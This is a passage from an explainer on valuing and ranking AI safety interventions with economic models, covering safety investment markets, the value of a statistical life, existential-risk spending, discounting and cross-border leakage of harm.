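For the comparison case, the analyst needs to know how much companies would spend on safety without any help, which the surplus formulas don't show. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this decision in a market where one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

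The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for access, each firm decides whether to add its own safety training, and the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. A firm's unit cost, before the access fee, is:

unit cost = a + b / (f + n^ρ)^β

Here f is the amount of safety data the firm collects, and n is the provider's amount, including a baseline for the model's initial safety. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. A higher β means that accidents fall faster as data accumulate. The cost a remains even with perfect training, and b scales the cost that training can reduce. Extra safety data therefore lower the supply curve, as in the worked example, but here companies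 choose how far it shifts.

Each firm has a target level of safety, T, and makes up the difference if the provider falls short:

f = T − n^ρ, or zero if the provider already meets the target

T = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its unit cost, and λ is the cost of a unit of data. Suppose the target is 100 and the provider supplies the equivalent of 40, so each firm adds 60. If a funder pays the provider to raise its contribution to 70, each firm cuts its own to 30 and the services are no safer. Firms fully offset any increase until the provider's contribution passes 100.

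Competition affects the target in two ways. A firm with lower costs takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain from investing comes at their expense. As a result, Tsoy finds that firms' targets are higher than the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. When product similarity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and there are more than seven firms, the target also exceeds the level that would maximise the combined gains of firms and customers. But competition also reduces each firm's sales and profit, which lowers the target. In an illustrative case with the same similarity and β = 1, going from two firms to ten cuts the target by about a third.

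The provider's incentives are different because one investment improves every firm's service. The more firms it supplies, the more it invests, and with enough firms it may do all the safety work itself. Adding firms can therefore reduce safety when there are few and increase it when there are many. The provider also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each unit of text, because per-unit pricing discourages use.

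Even so, the provider may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more investment, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for benefits to its rivals.

### Comparing interventions

Tsoy uses the model to compare several ways for a regulator to increase safety:

| Intervention | Effect on safety | Main drawback |
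|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for firms' services | Higher if the minimum is above the firms' target; otherwise none | Firms may stop using the model if the rule is too strict |
| Minimum safety effort by the provider | Higher once the provider's contribution passes the firms' target; otherwise none | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
| Higher fines for accidents | Higher if training can prevent most of the accidents | Lower profits and perhaps slower adoption |
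| Subsidy to firms | Higher while firms are still investing | Needs public money |
| Subsidy to the provider | Higher once firms have stopped investing | Needs public money |
| New liability for the provider | Higher if training can prevent most of the accidents; otherwise possibly lower | Lower profits |
| Moving part of firms' existing liability to the provider | None | Higher access fees |

Moving liability has no effect because the provider recovers the cost through its fees. New liability encourages investment by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages investment by making the whole business less profitable.

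Requiring the provider to make a minimum safety effort can raise profits and total surplus (the combined gains of companies and customers) without preventing any accidents. While firms are still adding their own training, a moderate requirement leaves total safety unchanged, but the provider does once the work that each firm would otherwise do separately. A surplus calculation would count that saving as a benefit, but a funder who aims to reduce harm should give the requirement no credit for safety in this case.

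These comparisons don't rank the options, because Tsoy works out each effect's direction but not its size in dollars. Some of the directions also depend on the model. Tsoy notes that Laufer and colleagues (2025) found weak safety regulation could backfire in a market with one provider and one firm. That doesn't happen in Tsoy's model, which represents competition and bargaining directly and uses a different formula for the cost of safety.

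### Adding harm to consumers

Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds companies' profits to what customers gain from the services. It includes harm to customers only where companies pay for it through fines or lost business. In an appendix, Tsoy subtracts the remaining harm. Here too, training can reduce only part of the harm.

One might expect this to justify more safety training in every case. But training makes each service cheaper to provide as well as safer. Customers then use more of it and suffer more of the harm that training cannot prevent. Counting consumer harm strengthens the case for training only if:

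b_c / b > a_c / (1 − a − w)

The left-hand side is the harm to customers that training prevents per dollar it saves firms. On the right, a_c is the harm per unit that training cannot prevent. The expression in brackets is the difference between the most any customer would pay for a unit and the cost of supplying it using a perfectly trained model, including the computing cost w.

Suppose each dollar firms save also spares customers 50 cents of harm, and the gap is $10. If $2 of harm per unit is unavoidable, the right-hand side is 0.2, which is below 0.5, so counting consumer harm justifies more training. If $6 is unavoidable, the right-hand side rises to 0.6, and counting consumer harm justifies less training. An analyst who counts only the reduction in harm per use could therefore recommend too much of this training, when limiting the most harmful uses might do more good.

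Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become less frequent with more data. The model also assumes that firms are identical, enforcement is perfect and the AI system doesn't help one firm drive its rivals out of business. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how companies would respond to a rule on chatbot errors than for ranking ways to prevent a disaster.

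### When one market is enough

A single-market model is usually enough to compare options that affect the same market, bring small cost savings and have similar effects on outsiders. Many errors then cancel out. If the analyst overestimates the market's size by 20 per cent, every option's benefits are 20 per cent too high, but the order by benefit–cost ratio stays the same.

The model may also be enough to sort options into broad groups. Nagy and Quddus expected that a general-equilibrium model would move most crops by no more than three places, which would rarely shift one between high, medium and low priority. They did not build such a model, but based this on tests of their assumptions and their knowledge of Pakistani farming. Small changes did affect the top of their list. Raising the supply elasticity of wheat by 0.1 cut the crop's net benefit per rupee from 80 to 63, which would move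 it from first place to third.

The model's clearest shortcoming is that it leaves out harm to outsiders. In the worked example, customers use 0.5 per cent more AI services. If those services already cause $50 billion of external harm a year and the technique doesn't make them safer, the extra use adds $250 million of harm, which offsets a quarter of the gain. If existing harm is $200 billion, the extra harm cancels the whole gain.

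The formulas assume competition, so market power also changes the result. If AI companies charge well above their costs, each extra sale brings more surplus than the formulas include. Suppose profit on the last unit sold is 20 per cent of its price. A 0.5 per cent increase in sales would then add about $100 million a year to the $1.0 billion gain. Options that expand a market with little competition may therefore deserve a higher rank, as long as the extra use causes little harm.

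Other signs are cost savings large enough to affect wages and incomes, and options that many people abroad would use. Before adding effects from linked markets, the analyst should check whether the researchers who estimated the elasticities held other prices fixed or let them adjust. Alston and colleagues point out that if the curves already let those prices adjust, the surplus in one market includes the effects in the others, so adding them would count them twice.

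The formulas also undervalue options that hardly affect any market, such as a freely published audit method. Audits usually raise AI companies' costs, and the formulas would count only that effect, so the method would rank last however much harm it prevented.

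## Valuing harm that no market prices

To credit the audit method with the harm it prevents, the analyst adds a second term:

net benefit = gain in surplus + (h₀ × Q₀ − h₁ × Q₁) − cost of the option

Here h is the external harm per unit of use, in dollars, and Q is the amount of use. Subscripts 0 and 1 denote values without and with the option.

If an option cuts harm per unit of use by a share r, total harm still rises if use grows by more than r / (1 − r). For a 10 per cent cut, that threshold is 11.1 per cent. A price fall of about 11 per cent would cause that much growth if the elasticity of demand is 1, and a fall of less than 6 per cent would be enough if it is 2.

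The extra term can reverse a ranking. The cheaper safety checks in the earlier example add $1.0 billion of surplus a year and raise use by 0.5 per cent. Suppose the audit method instead raises AI companies' costs by 0.5 per cent and cuts harm per unit by 3 per cent. With both elasticities at 1, it lowers surplus by $0.5 billion and use by 0.25 per cent. The annual benefits, before the cost of each project, depend on how much harm AI services already cause:

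| Existing external harm per year (illustrative) | Cheaper safety checks | Audit method |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 billion | −$0.50 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.90 billion | $0.15 billion |
| $50 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.12 billion |
| $200 billion | about zero | $5.99 billion |

The audit method moves ahead once existing harm exceeds about $40 billion a year. No market price tells the funder whether it does.

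### The value of a small risk of death

Some external harms have an obvious cost, such as the bill for repairing a hacked computer network. Deaths have no market price, so economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. It measures how people trade money against small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

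Researchers estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

If an AI safety option cuts the risk of death by 0.01 percentage points for 330 million people, it prevents 33,000 deaths on average. At $10 million per death prevented, this benefit is worth $330 billion.

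Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to a ten-year package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They put its cost at no more than $400 billion and assume it lowers the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. With a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 7 per cent over ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

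The package would still break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by only 0.062 percentage points. But Shulman and Thornley's assumed reduction is a judgement, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. The result therefore supports funding the whole package but doesn't show where an AI option should rank within it.

### Why large risks are different

Multiplying by the VSL overstates what people would pay to remove a large risk. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculates how quickly the value falls for someone with $60,000 and a 99 per cent chance of surviving the year. If the VSL is proportional to wealth and the person places no value on leaving money to others, the most they would pay to raise their chance of survival by δ leaves them with:

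money left = w / (1 + δ/s)^(sV/w)

Here w is their wealth, s is their original chance of survival and V is their VSL for very small risks, $10 million.

| Reduction in risk | Most the person would pay | Value per statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million |

Simple multiplication would give $100,000 for the largest reduction, more than the person has. The value falls because each payment leaves less money for food and housing, which makes the next payment harder to bear. Hammitt finds even $48,600 implausible because American households with similar incomes spend about $54,000 a year in total.

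A high starting risk, by contrast, raises the VSL. At a 50 per cent chance of survival, the VSL can almost double, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. This matters little for AI unless the risk is very high, because lowering the chance of survival from 99 to 90 per cent raises the VSL by at most 10 per cent.

The VSL also cannot simply be added up across a whole population. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, point out that the total can easily exceed the present value of a country's output over the next 40 years. US output is about $85,000 per person, so a VSL of $10 million equals almost 118 years of output per person.

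When risks are large, the value of each option also depends on which others are chosen. Martin and Pindyck model one kind of disaster that reduces consumption and another, such as a pandemic, that kills people. If society would give up 30 per cent of its consumption to avert the first and 20 per cent to avert the second, it would give up less than 44 per cent to avert both (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2). Averting one lowers the value of averting the other, so after choosing one large option, a funder should re-estimate the benefits of the rest.

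### Jones's model of existential risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses an economic model to find how much of its gross domestic product (GDP) a country should spend on preventing AI from causing human extinction. The model accounts for the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts people more than the last.

One person stands for the whole population. At the end of a dangerous period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. Until then, the person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They care only about their own life, and AI development continues whatever they do. The risk depends on spending, x:

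risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The value of the person's remaining life is 180 times annual consumption, based on a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000.

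The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 per cent increase in spending. The value of life is the discounted value of future life relative to current consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones multiplies 0.01 by 1 per cent by 180, which gives 1.8 per cent of GDP. The full model gives much higher figures:

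| Assumptions | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 per cent |
| Initial risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| Initial risk of 2 per cent | 23.2 per cent |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 per cent |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 per cent |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 per cent |
| Dangerous period of 20 years | 10.2 per cent |

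Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including initial risks from 0 to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations, but zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was too low or too difficult to reduce. Allowing initial risks of up to 10 per cent raised the average to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

### A problem with the units

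These percentages appear too high because the March 2025 version of the model mixes two units of time. This comes from checking Jones's arithmetic, not from a published criticism, and readers can reproduce it from the baseline figures. Spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points. With a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The first dollars spent are more effective than later ones, but even they return only about 40 cents each.

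The mismatch arises because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period. When both are measured in ten-year periods, life is worth 18 periods of consumption before discounting, not 180, and optimal spending in the baseline is zero. The same correction lowers every positive result in the simulations and makes results of zero more common.

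A rule from information security gives a similar answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's result that, under broad assumptions, the best level of protective spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. Jones values the removable half of the baseline risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP. The limit on spending is therefore about 22 per cent of a year's GDP, or 2.2 per cent a year for ten years, far below 15.8 per cent.

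Even after the correction, a higher risk would justify heavy spending. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. A risk of 5 per cent would justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP a year, and a risk of 10 per cent would justify 15.8 per cent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, although he does not tie those estimates to the next decade. Spending would also be worthwhile at a lower risk if it were more effective. If spending a year's GDP could eliminate 90 per cent of the removable risk, a 1 per cent initial risk would justify spending about 1.4 per cent of GDP a year.

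Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is usually worthwhile therefore depends more on the level of risk and the effectiveness of the spending than his results suggest. He repeated that conclusion in an interview with Gilson (2026).

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that, even with a risk of about 1 per cent, society would give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid existential catastrophe. The calculation uses a 3 per cent discount rate and assumes that AI would otherwise bring economic growth of 30 per cent a year. The result is the value of complete safety, so a funder would still need to estimate how much a particular project would reduce the risk.

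### Objections to spending on this basis

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) is a forum post summarising Jones's paper. A commenter objected that other ways of saving lives are far cheaper, noting that some charities save a life for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing governments in the terms they already use for their own citizens.

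That reply works for a government choosing among domestic policies, but not for a charity that values everyone equally. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. An AI project with the same budget would need to cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points to save as many. The charities might not be able to spend much more at the same cost per life, so the comparison is less useful for very large budgets.

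Spending might also increase the risk. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* noted that people working on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. Jones's model allows for spending that achieves nothing, but not for spending that raises the risk. A ranking can include that possibility. For example, if an option has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 20 per cent chance of raising it by 0.02, the expected reduction is only 0.002 points. For 330 million people, that is worth $66 billion, compared with $330 billion for a certain cut of 0.01 points.

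*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, would harm people. Such a system might have reasons to help them instead. This could justify a lower initial risk, but it would not remove the other danger Jones has in mind, that people will use AI to cause harm, such as by designing a virus.

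### Whose harm counts

Two funders can agree on every estimate of risk and still rank projects differently because they count different people. In a hypothetical example, three options cost the same. An emergency system cuts the risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, but only for the 330 million residents of one country. A shared audit method cuts everyone's risk by 0.004 points by preventing disasters that humanity would survive. Research on extinction risk cuts everyone's risk by 0.002 points.

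For future people, the table uses an assumption from one version of Jones's model. He adds a future generation as large as the present population and values each new life at twice the remaining life of an average adult today. Preventing extinction then counts three times as much as it does for the present population alone.

| Expected lives saved (illustrative) | One country | World of 8.2 billion | World and one future generation |
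|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency system | 33,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Shared audit method | 13,200 | 328,000 | 328,000 |
| Research on extinction risk | 6,600 | 164,000 | 492,000 (weighted) |

A different option ranks first in each column. In Jones's model, adding the future generation raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP, although both figures have the same problem with units.

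Funders can also give people abroad some weight, but less than residents. A government's aid budget offers a rough guide to how much. A government that will pay up to $100,000 to save a life abroad and up to $10 million to save one at home gives people abroad 1 per cent of the weight of residents. Nearly 8 billion people abroad then count as much as about 79 million residents, which adds 24 per cent to the value of an option that protects everyone equally.

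Using each country's own VSL would be another value judgement. Because the VSL rises with income, this method would favour saving people in rich countries over saving the same number in poor ones. A funder who wants every life to count equally should use the same VSL in every country.

Cooperation between countries can make an option worthwhile even if each government counts only the benefits to its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the global risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, but a group of countries could split the cost so that each gains more than it pays.

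Shulman and Thornley argue that giving future people very large weight would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would reject. They expect policy based on ordinary cost–benefit analysis to reduce the risk by almost as much, and their package passes that analysis without counting future people. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive in 2025.

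### The discount rate

Discounting reversed the ranking of the monitoring tool and the training method, and it can do the same for options that save lives. Suppose one option prevents deaths valued at $330 billion in five years and another prevents deaths valued at $660 billion in 25 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the later option is worth more today ($315 billion against $285 billion). At 7 per cent, the earlier one is worth almost twice as much as the later one ($235 billion against $122 billion).

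US agencies have used both of these rates. In November 2023, the White House budget office replaced them with a rate of 2 per cent. Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* explains that the office also set out when agencies could count effects outside the country. The office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

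Experts also disagreed about the changes. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* claims wide expert support for the 2 per cent discount rate. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that most of the nine official reviewers opposed central parts of the changes to both the discount rate and the rules on whose effects count. A funder should therefore publish the ranking at several discount rates and for each group of people it might reasonably count.

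Discounting should also allow for rising incomes, because leaving them out undervalues options that save lives later. If incomes and the VSL both grow by 2 per cent a year, then at a 3 per cent discount rate the present value of saving a life falls by only about 1 per cent for each year of delay.

### When catastrophic risk dominates

Even a slight change in the risk of a catastrophe can outweigh all of an option's effects in the market for AI services. The cheaper safety checks bring surplus worth about $5.0 billion today. A change of 0.00015 percentage points in the risk of death is worth as much in a country of 330 million people.

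Suppose the country faces a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in it, and that the risk rises in proportion to the use of AI services. The cheaper checks raise use by 0.5 per cent, which adds 0.005 percentage points to the risk. The result is 16,500 more expected deaths, a loss of $165 billion before discounting, or 33 times the gain in surplus. If the technique also made each use 1 per cent less risky, total risk would instead fall by about 0.005 percentage points, and the technique would be extremely valuable.

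A more detailed model of linked markets might change the estimate of surplus by 20 per cent, or $1 billion, which would hardly affect the result, but an error in predicting how much a lower price increases use could change the result completely. The analyst can therefore use a simple model for surplus, but must still estimate how prices affect risk and whether cheaper AI would speed up a race between developers. Estimating the effect of prices on risk may require a general-equilibrium model. For everyday harms such as chatbot errors, surplus and external harm may be similar in size, so both need careful estimates.

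The assumption that risk rises with total use matters just as much. If the danger comes mainly from a few of the most capable systems, cheaper computing for training them could increase it substantially, while cheaper customer service may not affect it.

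## Adding other countries and related markets

A technique developed in one country can lower prices in another, and a strict local rule can send customers to foreign providers. A single-market model leaves out both effects. A multi-market model covers several countries and related goods, but holds wages, incomes and the rest of the economy fixed.

### How a multi-market model works

Each country has its own supply and demand curve for each good. Trade links the countries, because a country that produces more than it uses sells the rest abroad. The world price settles where total production equals total use. Goods are also linked when people substitute one for another. If people drink more tea when coffee is expensive, the demand curve for tea also depends on the price of coffee. A computer then adjusts all the prices together until supply equals demand in every market.

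With one good, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose a technique cuts costs by a share K, but only for providers in one country, which supplies a share s of the world market. If elasticities are the same everywhere, the world price falls by:

Z = sKε / (ε + η)

This is the single-market formula with K multiplied by s, because the technique reaches only part of the world's supply. On each unit, buyers everywhere gain Z and providers in the adopting country gain K − Z. Providers elsewhere lose Z per unit because the price they receive falls but their costs stay the same.

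In an illustrative case, the world spends $100 billion a year on AI services. Companies in one country provide $40 billion of them, and customers there buy $30 billion. The technique cuts those companies' costs by 1 per cent, and both elasticities are 1, so the world price falls by 0.2 per cent. Leaving out the small triangles, the annual gains are:

| | Adopting country | Other countries | World |
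|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $320 million | −$120 million | $200 million |
| Buyers | $60 million | $140 million | $200 million |
| Total | $380 million | $20 million | $400 million |

The other countries gain a little as a group because they buy more AI services than they sell. If customers in the adopting country bought $60 billion of AI services instead of $30 billion, the other countries would be net sellers and lose $40 million.

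The analyst needs to calculate external harm separately for each country by multiplying the change in use there by the harm per unit of use, which may be much higher where oversight is weak.

### Counting each gain once

An analyst can easily count the same gain twice with this many markets in the model. Suppose a cheaper AI model saves software companies $400 million a year, and competition forces them to pass all of it on to their customers. The $400 million appears as a gain in both the market for access to AI models and the market for software. An analyst who adds the two reports $800 million, although the only real saving is $400 million of computing costs.

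The remedy is to add up gains by group of people instead of by market. The software companies pay $400 million less for the AI model and receive $400 million less from their customers, so they neither gain nor lose, and the customers gain $400 million.

Substitutes can lead to the double counting that Alston and colleagues warn about. If the demand curve for AI coding tools already accounts for changes in the prices of rival tools, the analyst should measure the total gain in the market for coding tools alone. The rest of the model should then be used only to find who gains and where use rises or falls.

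Demand and supply curves don't include external harm, so the analyst has to add it for every market, but should count each harm only once. If a chatbot built on a general-purpose AI model gives dangerous medical advice, the analyst should count the harm in the market for the chatbot or the market for the underlying model, but not both.

### Four potato projects

*Comparing modeling approaches for assessing priorities in international agricultural research* (Petsakos, Hareau and colleagues, 2018) examines how much these additions change a real ranking of four options for potato research. One option would improve seed systems, which supply farmers with healthy tubers to plant, because infected tubers carry disease from one season to the next. The other three would breed varieties that resist bacterial wilt, viruses or late blight, the disease that caused the Irish famine of the 1840s.

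Petsakos and colleagues put experts' estimates of what each technology would achieve into IMPACT, a world model of agriculture from the International Food Policy Research Institute. IMPACT covers many crops and countries and solves for prices over a series of years. It is a multi-commodity partial-equilibrium model rather than a general-equilibrium one, because the rest of the economy in the model doesn't respond to what happens on farms.

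The table gives the results for a static scenario, which leaves out future changes in background conditions. Target countries are those where the programme expects farmers to adopt the technology. Subtracting the first column of figures from the second gives the effect on everyone else.

| Research option | Net benefit, target countries | Net benefit, all countries | Effect on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
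| Seed systems | $226 million | −$24 million | −$250 million |
| Wilt resistance | $361 million | $111 million | −$250 million |
| Virus resistance | $2,032 million | $892 million | −$1,140 million |
| Blight resistance | $2,776 million | $1,254 million | −$1,522 million |

Counting all countries leaves the order of the options unchanged, but it removes more than half the net benefit of each and turns seed systems into a net loss. Potato prices fall in countries where farmers don't have the better seed or varieties, and growers there lose more than buyers gain.

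Ranking by internal rate of return gives a different order. Seed systems rank first in target countries, returning 42 per cent a year against 32 per cent for wilt resistance, but wilt resistance ranks first across all countries, returning 22 per cent against 4 per cent. The internal rate of return is higher when benefits come sooner, and seed systems probably pay off sooner because farmers can plant healthy tubers without waiting for breeders to develop a new variety. But each option costs other countries $250 million, which is more than the net benefit of seed systems in target countries and only 69 per cent of the net benefit of wilt resistance there.

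These estimates of losses abroad may be too high. IMPACT ties local prices to a world price, but fresh potatoes are heavy, spoil easily and mostly stay in the country where they are grown, so a farmer far from the target countries might hardly be affected. AI services are much easier to trade across borders, so assuming a world price would be more reasonable in a similar calculation for AI.

Rice and wheat hardly affected the results, although people eat both in place of potatoes. An invented example helps explain why. Suppose a 5 per cent fall in the price of potatoes makes people want 0.1 per cent less rice. If the elasticities of supply and demand for rice add up to 0.5, its price falls by 0.2 per cent. In a rice market worth $300 billion, growers lose about $600 million and buyers gain almost exactly as much, so the net loss is only about $0.3 million.

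Petsakos and colleagues argue that whether an analyst can safely leave out related goods depends on the intervention and the funder's objectives. A funder who cared mainly about rice growers' incomes could not ignore that $600 million. Two AI services are also much closer substitutes than potatoes and rice. If a rule makes one chatbot more expensive, many customers can switch within minutes to another, which may be less safe.

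Petsakos and colleagues also ran scenarios with different assumptions about the future. Net benefits varied widely, but the ranking did not change, because it depended mainly on the data describing each technology. A funder with limited time should therefore improve the experts' estimates before refining the scenarios.

### When harm moves abroad

Leakage measures how much of a local improvement reappears as harm elsewhere:

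leakage = increase in harm elsewhere / reduction in harm at home

world reduction in harm = reduction at home × (1 − leakage)

Suppose a country taxes the training of AI systems, and the yearly harm from training there falls from $10 billion to $7 billion. Some developers move their training abroad, where harm rises by $1.2 billion. This leakage offsets 40 per cent of the domestic reduction, so worldwide harm falls by $1.8 billion instead of $3 billion.

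The share of harm that moves can differ from the share of activity that moves. If 40 per cent of the lost training reappeared in a country where each unit did three times as much harm, leakage measured in harm would be 120 per cent, and the tax would increase total harm. If the same training moved to a safer country, leakage measured in harm would be below 40 per cent.

Research on energy illustrates how much the destination matters. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models where companies could build data centres if they sent computing work to places with enough electricity, instead of waiting for a connection nearby. In the model, carbon dioxide emissions from new capacity fall by 37.9 per cent overall, but moving capacity from Europe to North Africa raises emissions by 16.8 million tonnes a year.

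Distance is a weak barrier to moving AI computing. Halving the acceptable delay between user and data centre, from 100 to 50 milliseconds, raises the share of capacity still waiting for a connection by only around 3 per cent. *Moving bits instead of watts* is about power shortages and leaves out data security, so it shows that much AI computing could move but doesn't establish that a safety rule would cause this.

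Customers can also switch to unregulated providers without any data centre moving. Suppose AI services in one country cause $10 billion of harm a year. A safety rule cuts harm per use by 10 per cent, and the higher price reduces use by 3 per cent. Harm from the regulated services falls by $1.27 billion (1 − 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.127). If 60 per cent of the lost use goes to unregulated providers that cause twice as much harm per use as the regulated ones did before the rule, the switch adds $0.36 billion of harm. Leakage is then 28 per cent. For the rule to increase total harm, the unregulated services would have to cause more than about seven times as much harm per use as the regulated ones did before the rule.

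That calculation suits everyday harms spread over millions of uses. Catastrophic risk may come from a handful of training projects, in which case leakage could be near zero or near 100 per cent, depending on whether one company moves one project.

Leakage can also occur through the price of AI chips. When one country buys fewer chips, the price falls and other countries buy more. For a small cut in purchases, the share that reappears abroad is:

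leakage of chips = (1 − s)η / (ε + (1 − s)η)

Here s is the country's share of world purchases, η is the elasticity of demand for chips and ε is the elasticity of supply. For a country that buys a quarter of the world's chips, with η = 1, leakage is 100 per cent if manufacturers cannot change their output, because every chip the country gives up goes to another buyer. Leakage is 43 per cent with a supply elasticity of 1 and 13 per cent with an elasticity of 5. Chip factories take years to build, so leakage through this route may start high and fall as manufacturers adjust their plans.

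The location of a harm matters to a government that counts only its own residents. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how data centres raise nearby electricity bills. In Ohio, one utility told households to expect an increase of $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. If a data centre moves to another state, Ohio's households avoid that cost and their government can ignore the leakage.

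When harm from AI crosses borders or threatens the whole world, a country that drives development abroad is still exposed to the risk and may have lost its power to regulate it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American AI model. Patients in one country may then suffer from decisions that developers made in another.

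### When a local rule reduces harm elsewhere

Leakage can also be negative. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Negative Leakage*, model two sectors that each use a clean input (labour and capital) and a polluting one (carbon). Only one sector pays a higher carbon tax. Its product becomes more expensive, so consumers buy more from the other sector and that sector's emissions rise, which is ordinary, positive leakage.

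But companies in the taxed sector also replace carbon with labour and capital. A power company that swaps coal for wind turbines, for example, needs engineers and equipment that factories elsewhere would have used. Those factories produce less and burn less fuel. Leakage is negative if this effect outweighs the shift in consumer demand. That is more likely when companies can easily replace carbon and when consumers don't see the two products as close substitutes.

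Winchester and Rausch (2013), in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Emissions Leakage*, tested an earlier version of this argument numerically. Baylis and colleagues assume that suppliers will sell any amount of fossil fuel at the same price, so a tax in one place does not make fuel cheaper everywhere else, as it usually would. In a simple model with two regions and a 10 per cent carbon tax in one, Winchester and Rausch found negative leakage only under that assumption. They reason that emissions can fall in both regions only if total fuel supply falls by more than the taxed region's own cut.

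Winchester and Rausch then used a detailed model of the United States, with five regions and a tax of $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the West. When labour and capital could move freely between regions, leakage was positive in every case they tried. It was negative only when labour and capital could not move, fuel supply was almost perfectly elastic and companies had little scope to replace energy with other inputs. The resource effect that Baylis and colleagues describe requires labour and capital to move between regions, so even these cases don't support it. Winchester and Rausch conclude that models with realistic fuel supplies are unlikely to produce negative leakage. Such models typically use supply elasticities of 0.8 to 1.2 for coal and 0.5 to 0.8 for natural gas.

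Negative leakage also doesn't mean a policy is worthwhile. In a follow-up paper, *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney show that, leaving aside the benefit of lower emissions, the tax in their model lowers welfare whenever leakage is negative but can raise it when leakage is positive. The funder still has to weigh the reduction in harm against what the labour and capital would have produced in other work.

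Computing capacity is probably AI's closest counterpart to fossil fuel. If a country required people to review the work of AI agents, its companies might hire skilled staff from abroad and slow AI projects there. Total harm from computing would fall in both places only if the world also used fewer chips. While buyers are queuing for chips, those in another country will take the ones the regulated country gives up.

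### Do strict rules drive AI activity away?

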